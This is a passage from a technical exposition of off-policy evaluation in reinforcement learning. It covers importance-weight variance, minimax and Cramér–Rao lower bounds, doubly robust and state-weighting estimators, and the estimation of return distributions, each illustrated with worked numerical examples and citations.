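Paczolay and colleagues work this out for two normal (Gaussian) policies with the same mean. If the standard deviations are $\sigma_\pi$ and $\sigma_\beta$, the second moment is

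$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[w^2] = \frac{\sigma_\beta^2}{\sigma_\pi\sqrt{2\sigma_\beta^2-\sigma_\pi^2}} \qquad\text{if } \sigma_\beta^2 > \tfrac12\,\sigma_\pi^2$$

and infinite otherwise. So the behaviour policy's variance has to exceed half the target's. The table sets $\sigma_\beta = 1$.

| Target's standard deviation | Second moment, one step | Second moment, ten independent steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 62 |
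| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.11 | 2.9 |
| 1.4 | 3.57 | 338,000 |
| 1.42 | infinite | infinite |

The difference between 1.4 and 1.42 would hardly be visible on a plot of the two policies. It matters in the far tails, where the wider policy's density is many times the narrower one's. A target policy that is too narrow also raises the second moment, but more gradually. In the limit of a deterministic target, β has zero probability of choosing exactly the target's dose, so overlap fails and weighting cannot work.

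The second moment also grows with the distance $d$ between the two policies' means. If both policies have standard deviation σ, it is $e^{d^2/\sigma^2}$ for one step. A difference of one standard deviation gives 2.7 for one step and about 22,000 for ten.

With infinite variance, the full-trajectory estimator still converges to the true value, but slowly and with sudden jumps. A standard error computed from the log will be finite but meaningless. Many proofs about training algorithms that reuse old data rule out this problem by assuming a uniform bound on the variance of the weights, which this example violates. Limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure of how much a policy has changed, does not prevent infinite variance either. In the 1.42 case, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is only about 0.16, while the chi-square divergence is infinite.

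### What no estimator can avoid

The calculations so far concern estimators that multiply returns by weights, and another estimator might do better on the same log. Three sets of theorems address this for the mean return. (There are comparable limits for the CDF and CVaR.)

Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2015), in *Toward Minimax Off-policy Value Estimation*, study a single decision among a finite number of actions, with both policies known and the rewards unknown. They first split the mean squared error of the full-trajectory estimator into two parts. Let $r(a)$ be the mean return of action $a$ and $\sigma^2(a)$ its variance:

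$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{V_1+V_2}{n},\qquad V_1=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\beta(a)}\,\sigma^2(a),\qquad V_2=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\beta(a)}\,r(a)^2 - v_\pi^2$$

$V_1$ comes from the randomness of the returns, and $V_2$ comes from the weights. $V_2$ would remain even if every action always gave the same return. In the example, $V_1$ is 14.58 and $V_2$ is 59.29, so the weights account for four fifths of the error.

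Li and colleagues then prove that as the log grows, no estimator can guarantee an error below $V_1/n$ for every reward distribution with those variances (a *minimax* bound). An estimator can avoid $V_2$ by averaging the recorded returns separately for each action and combining the averages using π's probabilities. On the ten records this gives 0.9 × 8.33 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.9, and the method reaches the $V_1/n$ limit in the long run.

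Importance weighting gives the same 7.9 if the evaluator replaces β's true probabilities (50% each) with the frequencies in the log (60% and 40%). The logged frequencies work better than the true probabilities because they correct for β having picked A more than half the time by chance. The weighted estimator makes a similar correction. Li and colleagues show that this estimator also falls short of the limit in general, but in the example its long-run error is 15.4/$n$, only 6% above the minimum.

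So at one step, nearly all of the error that belongs to the weights can be removed. But what remains still depends on them. If the returns have the same variance σ² whatever the action, then $V_1 = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[w^2]$, and the limit becomes

$$\frac{V_1}{n} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}$$

In this setting the effective sample size measures how much the log contains about π, and no estimator can make it larger.

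Li and colleagues have a second bound for actions that the log may lack altogether. Take any set $S$ of actions, and let the mean returns lie anywhere between 0 and $R_{\max}$. With probability $(1-\beta(S))^n$ the log contains no action from $S$. In that case nobody can tell a world where those actions return 0 from one where they return $R_{\max}$. The two values of π differ by $\pi(S)R_{\max}$, and any guess is at least half that distance from one of them. The mean squared error that an estimator can guarantee is therefore at least

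$$\tfrac14\,R_{\max}^2\,\pi(S)^2\,(1-\beta(S))^n$$

The bound applies to long trajectories if we treat each whole sequence of choices as one action. Twenty choices between A and B make about a million sequences. Let $S$ be the 21 sequences with at most one B. The target policy produces one of them 39% of the time, but a log of 10,000 trajectories has an 82% chance of containing none. The bound then implies that any estimator has a typical error of at least 18% of the range of returns. With ten steps, this minimum error is only about 0.1%, and the noise term $V_1/n$ matters instead.

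Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025), in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, put the limit in terms of probability instead of average error. For any second moment of at least 3 and a large enough log, they construct a pair of distributions for which every estimator errs by at least

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt6}\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)\;\mathbb{E}_\beta[w^2]}{n}}$$

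with probability at least δ, where δ is below 25%. For 10,000 trajectories and the ten-step second moment of 141, that is an error of 7% of the largest return at least one time in ten. Their construction again relies on an outcome that is rare under β and much more common under π, so that the log may miss it. The bound shows that some problems with this second moment are that hard, but others may be easier.

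The theorem closest to the sequential problem is in Jiang and Li (2015), *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. They use the Cramér–Rao inequality, a classical lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators. In their setting the states form a tree. Each state is the complete history so far, so two trajectories that have separated never meet again. Observations and actions are discrete, and the only reward comes at the end. Write $w_{1:t-1}$ for the product of the first $t-1$ ratios and $V(s_t)$ for the return that π can expect from state $s_t$ onwards. Then every unbiased estimator has a variance of at least

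$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{H+1}\mathbb{E}_\beta\Big[w_{1:t-1}^2\;\mathrm{Var}_t\big(V(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathrm{Var}_t$ is the variance that the environment adds at step $t$, given everything before it, and the final "state" $s_{H+1}$ encodes the reward. The formula multiplies the environment's randomness at each step by the squared weight of the actions that led to it. If the task in the two-action example ends in success or failure with the same variance $\sigma^2$ whatever the agent did, the last term is $1.64^H\sigma^2/n$, the same figure that comes from $V_1$.

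The Cramér–Rao bound and the minimax bound for missing actions each have limits that the other partly makes up for. The Cramér–Rao bound applies only to unbiased estimators, which excludes weighted and clipped estimators and most learned models. It also falls to zero when the environment is deterministic, as some software environments nearly are, because an estimator that used the exact $V$ would then have no variance. The minimax bound covers every estimator and doesn't require randomness, but it describes the worst case, so an evaluator who knows more about the rewards may do better.

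### When trajectories share states

These results all require that the problem has no reusable structure. Suppose instead that the twenty choices repeat the same decision in the same state, with a reward recorded at every step. Then 10,000 trajectories contain 200,000 records of one decision. Estimating the total return of 170 from the average reward of each action gives a typical error of about 0.17, while the full-trajectory estimator has a typical error of about 250 on the same log.

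The exponential growth for this log comes from weighting whole trajectories, not from a shortage of data. This method does not use the environment's *Markov property*, the property that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

The same problem affects *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014), an earlier version of the minimax paper. Li and colleagues extend their bounds to sequences, with known transition probabilities and unknown rewards, by treating each trajectory as a separate action. This ignores that two trajectories often pass through the same state and action and so share a reward. The extended lower bound is safe to use only where the return depends on the sequence as a whole.

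Jiang and Li prove how much the structure can help. In an appendix they let different histories lead to the same state, as long as each state belongs to a single time step. The lower bound keeps its form, but the cumulative weight gives way to a ratio for the state and action alone:

$$w_{1:t-1}\quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{\Pr_\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})}{\Pr_\beta(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})}$$

The new bound is never higher than the old one. How much lower it is depends on how much information about earlier choices the state retains. If the state is independent of earlier choices, the ratio in the example is 1.8 or 0.2 at every step, and its second moment stays at 1.64. But if the state includes a count of the As so far, the ratio for each state equals the full weight of the trajectories that lead there, so merging them does not lower the bound. The same may be true of a patient's chart if past doses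 have lasting effects.

An evaluator also has to decide what counts as a state, and may get it wrong. Jiang and Li defend the tree for this reason, arguing that every assumption made during evaluation makes the result less credible. The WebShop agent sees only pages, so treating the whole history as the state is the cautious choice, and the exponential bound then applies.

### Choosing a better behaviour policy

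The variance formula takes β as given, but where an evaluator can still decide how to collect data, it can be read in reverse. The task becomes to find the β that makes $\mathbb{E}_\beta[w^2G^2]$ as small as possible. For a single decision the answer is

$$\beta^*(a)\;\propto\;\pi(a)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[G^2\mid a]}$$

In the example this means picking A about 95.5% of the time. The variance per record is then 7.6, compared with 73.9 under the original β and 10.35 under π itself, so 1,000 records from $\beta^*$ give about as precise an estimate as 1,350 from π. Off-policy data can therefore be better than on-policy data. If each action had a fixed positive return, the variance under $\beta^*$ would be zero, because every weighted return would equal $v_\pi$ exactly.

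$\beta^*$ depends on the returns, which are what the evaluator wants to learn, so in practice researchers estimate it from earlier data. Hanna, Thomas, Stone and Niekum introduced this approach to reinforcement learning in 2017 as "behaviour policy search". They adjusted the parameters of β by gradient descent to lower the variance, and their estimates were more accurate than those from running the target policy. According to Chen, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, behaviour policy search can get stuck at poor solutions, is sensitive to its settings and needs complete trajectories collected live.

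Chen and colleagues add a safety limit, because the policy that gives the most precise estimate may be dangerous to run. Each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the new policy's expected cost may not exceed that of the target policy π by more than a chosen margin. The method works backwards from the last step, solving one small optimisation problem per state. They prove that the resulting policy gives an estimate with no more variance than running π would, because π satisfies the cost limit and so the best policy within the limit cannot be worse than π.

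Chen and colleagues tested the method with the margin set to zero. On grids with 1,000 and 27,000 states, their policy's cost per trajectory was about 15% lower than the target's. An earlier method that minimises variance alone was slightly more precise per trajectory but cost about 60% more than the target. On five simulated robots, their method reached the same accuracy as running π with between 25% and 57.5% less total cost. The variance-only method cost more than running π on three of the five. These gains depend on having enough earlier data to estimate the policy, since the proof covers the exact optimum, not an estimate of it. Chen and colleagues recommend running π itself when the earlier data are very scarce.

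A simulator can supply the missing data, but a policy tuned to a simulator may have high variance in the real system. In *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) therefore adjust β to reduce the variance while an adversary changes the simulator's transition probabilities, within a range the user sets, to make the variance as large as possible. In their experiments, their method was less sensitive to simulator errors than earlier methods.

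These methods are all designed to estimate the mean, and a policy that does this efficiently can be a poor choice for measuring risk. An action that always returns 0 adds nothing to the mean, so $\beta^*$ never takes it. Chen, Liu and Zhang allow such omissions because the estimate stays unbiased. But if a return of 0 is the disaster, and π takes that action one time in twenty, the log will not include it. To estimate the probability of a disaster, the formula should use an indicator of the disaster in place of $G$, which shifts β towards the actions that cause it. That policy may then exceed the cost limit, and it may be unwise to run in any case.

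*Defensive importance sampling* is a simpler precaution that works for any outcome. It draws a fraction λ of the trajectories from π and the rest from β, then weights each one against the mixture:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{\Pr_\pi(\tau)}{\lambda\Pr_\pi(\tau)+(1-\lambda)\Pr_\beta(\tau)} \le \frac1\lambda$$

Neither the weights nor their second moment can exceed 1/λ, whatever the horizon. Paczolay and colleagues use the technique to train policies without assuming a limit on the variance, as do Cesani, Papini and Restelli (2026) in *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal*. With λ at 10%, a log of 10,000 trajectories has an effective sample size of at least 1,000 even in the twenty-step example, where β alone gave less than one. Almost all of that effective sample size comes from the 1,000 trajectories that π produced, so an evaluator can use the method only if they can run π at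 least that often.

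## Estimators that add a model or weight states instead of trajectories

An evaluator with only logged data has to assume more about the environment to avoid the exponential variance of trajectory weights. Some methods replace the weights with a learned model, some use the weights only to correct a model, and some weight individual states instead of whole trajectories. In their standard forms, all of them estimate the mean return.

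### The direct method

A *direct method* learns from the log how the environment behaves and then calculates the return that π would earn. It uses no importance weights. One version fits a complete model of the environment and runs π inside it, as Liu, Xiong and colleagues do with their learned model of WebShop. Another version learns only the *action value* $Q(s,a)$, the return that π can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Averaging $Q$ over π's actions gives the state's value $V(s)$, and the *Bellman equation* links each state to the next one, $s'$:

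$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma V(s')\mid s,a\big],\qquad V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)$$

*Fitted Q evaluation* solves this equation by repeated regression:

1. Start with an estimate $\hat Q$ that is zero everywhere.
2. For every logged step, compute the target $r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\hat Q(s',a')$.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the target from $s$ and $a$, and use it as the new $\hat Q$.
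4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. With horizon $H$ this takes $H$ rounds, working backwards from the last step.
5. Average the estimated $V$ over the starting states in the log.

The target in step 2 averages over π's action probabilities, so a logged trajectory stays useful even after β takes an action that π would never take. For the repeated choices between A and B, the regression amounts to averaging each action's rewards, which was far more accurate than weighting whole trajectories.

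Jiang and Li note that regression-based estimates have low variance and negligible bias if the state representation is exact and every state-action pair appears often enough. Real problems usually have far more pairs than the log contains, so the regression must generalise from some states to others. If the chosen type of regression cannot represent the true values, the estimate has a bias that is hard to measure from the data.

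For example, suppose a treatment has two steps and the infection can become resistant to A. A works 90% of the time at first, but only 50% of the time in a patient who has already had it. A returns 10 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and B always returns 4. At both steps, β picks A half the time and π picks it 90% of the time. The true value of π is 8.5 for the first step and 5.26 for the second, or 13.76 in total.

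Suppose the regression uses the step and the action but leaves out the earlier treatment. In the log, half the patients who get A at the second step have had it before, so A averages 7 there, but under π 90% of them would have had it before. The direct estimate is therefore 8.5 + 6.7 = 15.2, and a longer log would not improve it.

Ordinary checks would not reveal the problem, because the model correctly predicts the average recorded reward for each step and action, and would do so on fresh records from β too. It predicts 7 both for patients who got A twice, whose true average is 5, and for patients who got B and then A, whose average is 9, so the errors cancel. An evaluator who split the records by earlier treatment would find the error, but a real patient's chart can be split in thousands of ways.

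### Correcting the model with weights

A *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's prediction and adds an importance-weighted correction of its errors. For a single decision with ratio $\rho=\pi(a\mid s)/\beta(a\mid s)$, it is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\hat V(s)+\rho\,\big(r-\hat Q(s,a)\big)$$

The average of $\rho\,\hat Q(s,a)$ under β equals $\hat V(s)$, by the same cancellation as in importance weighting. The two model terms therefore cancel on average, however bad the model is, leaving the unbiased estimate $\rho r$.

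For the ten records in the two-action example, a model fitted on other data might predict 8 for A and 4 for B, which gives a direct estimate of 7.6. The correction adds 1.8 × 2 for each of the five successful As and subtracts 1.8 × 8 for the failed one. This averages 0.36 over the ten records, so the doubly robust estimate is 7.96. The table shows how the quality of the model affects each method.

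| Model's predictions for A and B | Direct estimate | Expected doubly robust estimate | Typical doubly robust error, ten records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 4 (exact) | 8.5 | 8.5 | 1.21 |
| 8 and 4 | 7.6 | 8.5 | 1.24 |
| 5 and 5 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 1.68 |
| 0 and 0 (no model) | 0 | 8.5 | 2.72 |
| 0 and 10 | 1.0 | 8.5 | 3.00 |

Even a mediocre model removes much of the noise, but one that ranks the actions in reverse order is worse than no model.

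Jiang and Li extend the estimator to many steps by writing the per-decision estimator backwards. Each step then looks like a single decision whose outcome is the reward plus the estimate for the rest of the trajectory. Applying the one-step formula at each step gives

$$D_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\,\big(r_t+\gamma D_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big),\qquad D_{H+1}=0$$

where $D_1$ is the estimate from one trajectory. The proof that it is unbiased also runs backwards. If $D_{t+1}$ has the right average for every state $s_{t+1}$, then $r_t+\gamma D_{t+1}$ has the average $Q(s_t,a_t)$, and the one-step argument shows that $D_t$ has the average $V(s_t)$.

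The proof assumes that the action probabilities are correct and that the model was not fitted on the trajectories to which the formula is applied. Jiang and Li therefore split the log into parts, fit a model on all but one, apply the formula to the remaining part, and repeat this for each part so that every trajectory contributes to the average.

In the resistance example, the correction averages −1.44, which brings the direct estimate of 15.2 to the true value of 13.76. It works because the trajectory weight is nine times as large for a patient who got A twice as for one who got B and then A.

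The name "doubly robust" refers to a second protection, for cases where the evaluator has to estimate β. If the estimated probabilities are $\hat\beta$, the bias for one decision is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\Big(\frac{\beta(a)}{\hat\beta(a)}-1\Big)\big(Q(a)-\hat Q(a)\big)$$

Each term of the bias multiplies an error in the probabilities by an error in the model, so the bias disappears if either the probabilities or the model is right. If the evaluator believes that β picked A 60% of the time and the model predicts 8 and 4, weighting alone converges to 7.25, the direct method to 7.6, and the doubly robust estimator to 8.35.

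### The variance that remains

Jiang and Li's formula for the variance shows what a good model can remove. Write Δ for the model's error $\hat Q-Q$, and let the subscript $t$ mean "given everything before step $t$":

$$\mathrm{Var}_t(D_t)=\mathrm{Var}_t\big(V(s_t)\big)+\mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{Var}(\rho_t\Delta\mid s_t)\big]+\mathbb{E}_t\big[\rho_t^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r_t)\big]+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[\rho_t^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{t+1}(D_{t+1})\big]$$

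With a perfect model, the term with Δ is zero. The next state and reward are still random, and the last term multiplies the resulting variance by a squared ratio for every earlier step. In the repeated A-or-B choice, the variance with a perfect model is $14.58\,(1+1.64+\dots+1.64^{H-1})$, which still grows exponentially with $H$.

On the tree-shaped problems of the previous section, where each state can be reached by only one history, this remaining variance equals the Cramér–Rao bound, so an unbiased estimator that makes no assumption about shared states cannot have lower variance. Jiang and Li also give a variant that removes the variance caused by random transitions, but it uses a learned transition model and becomes biased if that model is wrong.

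Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, accept a small bias to reduce variance. Their *weighted doubly robust* estimator divides the weights at each step by their sum over the log. Like the weighted estimator, it is biased towards the return of β on small logs and converges to the true value as the log grows, provided that there is overlap and the weights are bounded. It can still do worse than a plain model, because large weights can amplify small random corrections.

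Thomas and Brunskill therefore blend the model with the weighted doubly robust estimator. For each step $j$, they form an estimate that uses importance-weighted corrections up to step $j$ and the model's predictions after that. These estimates range from the pure model to the full weighted doubly robust estimator. Their method, MAGIC, takes the weighted average that minimises the estimated mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias.

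The bias is hard to estimate because it depends on the unknown true value. MAGIC computes a confidence interval around the weighted doubly robust estimate and uses each candidate's distance from that interval as its estimated bias. It treats a candidate inside the interval as unbiased.

In the resistance example, the method cannot detect the model's error of 1.44 until the interval is narrow enough to exclude the model's estimate. On long trajectories, an accurate interval may never become that narrow, and the blend then relies on the model with no way to check it. The interval can also be too narrow if the log happens to lack trajectories with large weights. The method still depends on the weights because it has no other way to detect the model's bias.

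### Weighting states

State weighting starts from the fact that a mean return depends only on how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that π spends on a state-action pair, counting later steps for less if there is discounting. The average reward per step is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[r]=\mathbb{E}_{d_\beta}\!\left[\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_\beta(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}\,r\right]$$

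When an estimator weights states instead of trajectories, each weight is a ratio of state visit frequencies times a single action probability ratio. It contains no product over steps, and its size depends on how differently the target and behavior policies distribute visits across states.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu et al., 2018) illustrates the gain with an agent that moves around a circle of states. β steps clockwise 90% of the time, and π steps anticlockwise 90% of the time. The second moment of the trajectory weights is 8.1 after one step and more than a billion after ten. By symmetry, both policies visit every state equally often in the long run, so the ratio of visit frequencies is 1. The state-based weight multiplies this ratio by the one-step action ratio, so its second moment stays at 8.1 however many steps the agent takes.

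The state weight at a given step is the average trajectory weight over all logged paths that reach the same state and action. Averaging removes the differences between paths, which do not matter if the future depends only on the current state.

The hard part is estimating $d_\pi(s)$, since π has never run. Liu, Tang and colleagues use a conservation rule, which is that the weight flowing into each state has to equal the weight in it. If $w(s)$ is the correct ratio of visit frequencies, every function $f$ of the state satisfies

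$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\beta}\big[w(s)f(s)\big]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_1}\big[f(s_1)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{d_\beta}\big[w(s)\,\rho\,f(s')\big]$$

The log is enough to check this equation for a proposed $w$. The method searches for the $w$ that minimizes the largest violation over a chosen set of test functions. Liu, Tang and colleagues prove that if the set contains π's true value function, the error of the estimated value is at most this largest violation. The guarantee therefore needs an assumption about the test functions like the one the direct method makes about its regression.

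Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, handle a fixed horizon without a search. They start from the recorded first states and work forwards. At each step they count the transitions between states, weight each one by its single action ratio, and so estimate where π would be next. If no expected reward exceeds $R_{\max}$, no reward variance exceeds σ², and the state and action ratios never exceed $\tau_s$ and $\tau_a$, then for a large enough log

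$$\mathrm{MSE}\le\frac{4}{n}\,\tau_a\tau_s\,\big(H\sigma^2+H^3R_{\max}^2\big)$$

The limit grows with the cube of the horizon instead of exponentially. For large logs, the error is within a factor of $H$ of the Cramér–Rao bound for problems with shared states. The theorem requires every state that π visits to appear often in the log, so it suits problems with few states. It also requires $\tau_s$ to stay moderate as the horizon grows.

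Both methods use β's action probabilities. Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, estimate the state-action ratio without them, so the log may come from several unknown policies. Their starting point is that the function $x(s,a)$ minimising

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}[x^2]-\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[x]$$

is the desired ratio. The second average needs data from π, which do not exist. So they write $x(s,a)$ as $\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]$, where ν is a new function to learn and $a'$ is π's action in the next state. Summed along π's trajectories, everything cancels except the first step, and the second average becomes $(1-\gamma)$ times the average of ν over starting states and π's first actions. Logged transitions, starting states and π's own probabilities are then enough. The method still requires that the log contain every pair that π visits, with a bounded ratio.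 It also gives up the protection that recorded probabilities offer when β acted on information missing from the log.

All these methods depend on Markov states. In the resistance example, if the evaluator defines the state as the step number alone, each A at the second step has a state weight of 1.8, whatever came before it, and the estimate converges to 15.2, the same wrong answer the direct method gave. If the state includes the earlier treatment, both methods converge to 13.76. Trajectory weights are correct in either case.

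State weighting also loses information about risk. A policy that earns 10 twice or 0 twice, with equal probability, collects each reward as often on average as a policy that always earns 10 once and 0 once. Both have a mean total of 10, but the first has a 50% chance of earning nothing. An evaluator can add the reward so far to the state, but then fewer paths share a state and the weights vary more again.

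### How accurate an estimator can be

*Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) derives the lowest error that an estimator can achieve with a large log, with and without the Markov property. The limit applies to all *regular* estimators, roughly those that remain stable under tiny changes in the environment. This limit generally grows exponentially with the horizon without the Markov property and polynomially with it.

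The limit depends on both the environment and the estimator's assumptions. An estimator designed for any process is subject to the larger limit even when the process is Markov.

Kallus and Uehara also give an estimator that reaches the smaller limit. It is the doubly robust formula with the state-action ratio in place of the cumulative weight:

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\hat V(s_{i,1})+\sum_{t=1}^H \frac{\hat d_{\pi,t}(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})}{\hat d_{\beta,t}(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})}\big(r_{i,t}+\hat V(s_{i,t+1})-\hat Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\big)\Big]$$

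The estimate is consistent if either the ratios or the action values are estimated consistently. It reaches the limit if the errors in both shrink at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, a rate that many flexible machine learning methods can achieve. With 10,000 trajectories, two errors of about 0.1 multiply to about 0.01, the same size as ordinary sampling noise. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) proposes a similar combination for trajectories that never end.

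The table shows how much each improvement helps in the repeated A-or-B choice. It gives typical errors for a log of 10,000 trajectories with a reward at every step, where the true value of π is 8.5 per step. The error for the state weighting of Xie and colleagues is the leading term of their error formula.

| Estimator | 10 steps (true value 85) | 20 steps (170) | 40 steps (340) |
|---|---|---|---|
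| Full-trajectory weights | 11 | 250 | 71,000 |
| Doubly robust, perfect model | 0.56 | 6.7 | 950 |
| State weighting | 1.4 | 3.7 | 10 |
| State weighting with a perfect model | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

A perfect model combined with trajectory weights outperforms state weighting alone at ten steps but is useless at forty. These figures overstate the performance of methods that assume a single repeated state, because here that assumption is exactly correct and the ratio of visit frequencies is 1.

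*Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019), also by Kallus and Uehara, extends the analysis to infinitely long trajectories. If the environment's rules can change over time, evaluation is feasible only for policies close to β. If the rules are fixed and the states are Markov, one long trajectory can be enough to evaluate a policy quite different from β.

### Where value regression breaks down

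Fitted Q evaluation can fail even when the log covers all the relevant states and the regression can represent π's true values. A variation on an example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy shows this. There are two states, and both always lead to the second. All rewards are zero. The regression has one parameter θ and predicts θ for the first state and 2θ for the second, so θ = 0 is exactly right. Half the log comes from each state, and γ is 0.95.

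Each round sets the target in both states to 0.95 × 2θ = 1.9θ. The best-fitting new parameter is 1.14θ, so any error grows by 14% per round and is about 700 times larger after 50 rounds.

van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, trace such failures to a mismatch. The Bellman equation shrinks errors when π's visit frequencies determine how much each state counts, but the regression counts states by their frequency in the log. The usual remedy is to assume *Bellman completeness*, which means that the regression can represent the exact target in every round and not just the final answer. In the example it cannot, because the targets in the two states are equal and the predictions differ by a factor of two.

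State weights can also correct the mismatch. Starting from the first state, π spends 5% of its discounted time there and 95% in the second. If the regression weights the records in those proportions, θ shrinks by about 4% per round and converges to zero.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove a stronger result that applies to every method. They assume that the action values of every policy are exactly linear in $d$ known features and that the log covers all directions of the feature space evenly. Even so, estimating a policy's value to within a constant error can take on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records. With ten features, that is about 10 million records for ten steps and 95 trillion for twenty.

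Their hard case contains a special state that the target policy visits but that never appears in the log. The features link its value to the values of logged states, so that it grows by a factor of $\sqrt{d/2}$ with each step back from the end. A reward at the last step that is too small to detect in the noise therefore becomes a large difference in value at the start.

Amortila and colleagues reduced the idea to an example with two states in 2020. The first state gives no reward and leads to the second, which gives a reward of $r$ forever. With γ = 0.9, the values are 9$r$ and 10$r$, which are linear in a single feature that equals 0.9 in the first state and 1 in the second. If the log contains only the first state, it covers the only feature. But the Bellman equation for that state is 0.9θ = 0 + 0.9θ, which is true for every θ, so even an infinite log cannot determine $r$.

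Both hard cases lack overlap in the usual sense, because π visits states that the log does not contain. The results show that linearity in good features is not enough to make up for this. They describe worst cases, so regression may work well on a given problem, but an evaluator needs some reason beyond linearity to expect that.

More recent work has looked for weaker assumptions. Van der Laan and Kallus estimate the state-action ratio by repeated fitting, using a procedure that matches how the Bellman equation for visit frequencies shrinks errors. Their method requires overlap and a model class that can represent the true ratio, but no completeness condition. It can also supply the weights that stabilise fitted Q evaluation.

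Where overlap fails, they estimate only the reward that π collects before it first reaches an uncovered state-action pair. If rewards are never negative, this is a lower bound on π's value, ignoring estimation error. The same approach would understate the probability of a disaster, as the full-trajectory estimator does.

### Regression as a form of weighting

Direct methods do not compute importance weights, but many assign weights implicitly, as averaging the ten A-or-B records by action did. Conversely, Xie and colleagues' state weighting can be read as a model estimate that multiplies each state's estimated frequency by its estimated reward.

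The connection extends to linear regression. Suppose there is one decision, with features $\phi(s,a)$ whose average under π is $\bar\phi_\pi$, and let $\hat\Sigma$ be the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the log. The least-squares estimate of π's value is

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat w_i\,r_i,\qquad \hat w_i=\bar\phi_\pi^\top\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\phi(s_i,a_i)$$

The linear regression estimate is a weighted average of the recorded rewards, with weights that depend on the features and not on the rewards. If the features only indicate A or B, the weights on the ten records are 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for A and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for B, which are the importance weights under the logged frequencies. With other features, the weights approximate the true ratio as well as a linear function can. Fitted Q evaluation with linear features is also a weighted sum of rewards, because each round is a linear regression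 on the previous round's results. A neural network has no such simple formula, but it also has to predict π's results from the records collected under β.

The formula still produces weights when overlap fails. Suppose β gave half the patients a dose of 1 and half a dose of 2, and π would give everyone a dose of 4. Importance weighting cannot evaluate π, because no patient received that dose. A straight-line regression on dose gives weights of −4 to the patients who received 1 and 6 to those who received 2. These average 1, as importance weights should, but the negative weights mean that better results at the lower dose reduce the estimate. The variance is 26 times what it would be if the same number of patients had received a dose of 4, assuming results vary equally at every dose. The estimate is unbiased if results are linear in dose up to 4. If the drug becomes toxic above a dose of 3,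 the estimate is wrong, and the error cannot be detected from the log because no patient received a dose above 2.

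## Estimating the distribution of returns and its risk measures

The methods described so far estimate only the mean return. An evaluator needs the whole distribution of returns under π to find the probability of a disaster or the average of the worst tenth of outcomes. The evaluator can estimate this distribution with the same importance weights, but has to apply them differently.

### A correct mean with the wrong spread

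Multiplying each recorded return by its weight gives the correct mean for π but generally the wrong distribution. In the two-action example, a success of A becomes 1.8 × 10 = 18, a failure stays at 0, and every B becomes 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. These products average 8.5, the same as π's returns, but their median is 0.8 instead of 10, their CVaR at 25% is 0.64 instead of 4.0, and their variance is 73.9 instead of 10.35.

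Multiplying a return by its importance weight changes the size of the outcome, when the weight should change how often the outcome counts. The mean is the same either way, since counting a return of 10 twice adds as much as counting a return of 20 once. Measures of spread or of the tail generally differ.

Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, prove that the sample variance of the weighted returns is in general neither unbiased nor consistent. Weighting the squared deviations from the estimated mean is consistent but still biased, because some terms contain the square or cube of a record's weight. They start instead from

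$$\mathrm{Var}(G_\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\beta[w\,G^2]-\big(\mathbb{E}_\beta[w\,G]\big)^2$$

They estimate the first term from the whole log. For the second, they split the log in half, estimate the mean from each half, and multiply the results. The halves are independent, so the product is right on average, and the variance estimator is unbiased and consistent. Its estimates can be negative, though. For example, seven successful As and three Bs give a first term of 127. If one half of the log holds four of the As, the product is 162 and the estimated variance is −35. Replacing negative estimates with zero brings back bias.

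### Why the shortcuts do not carry over

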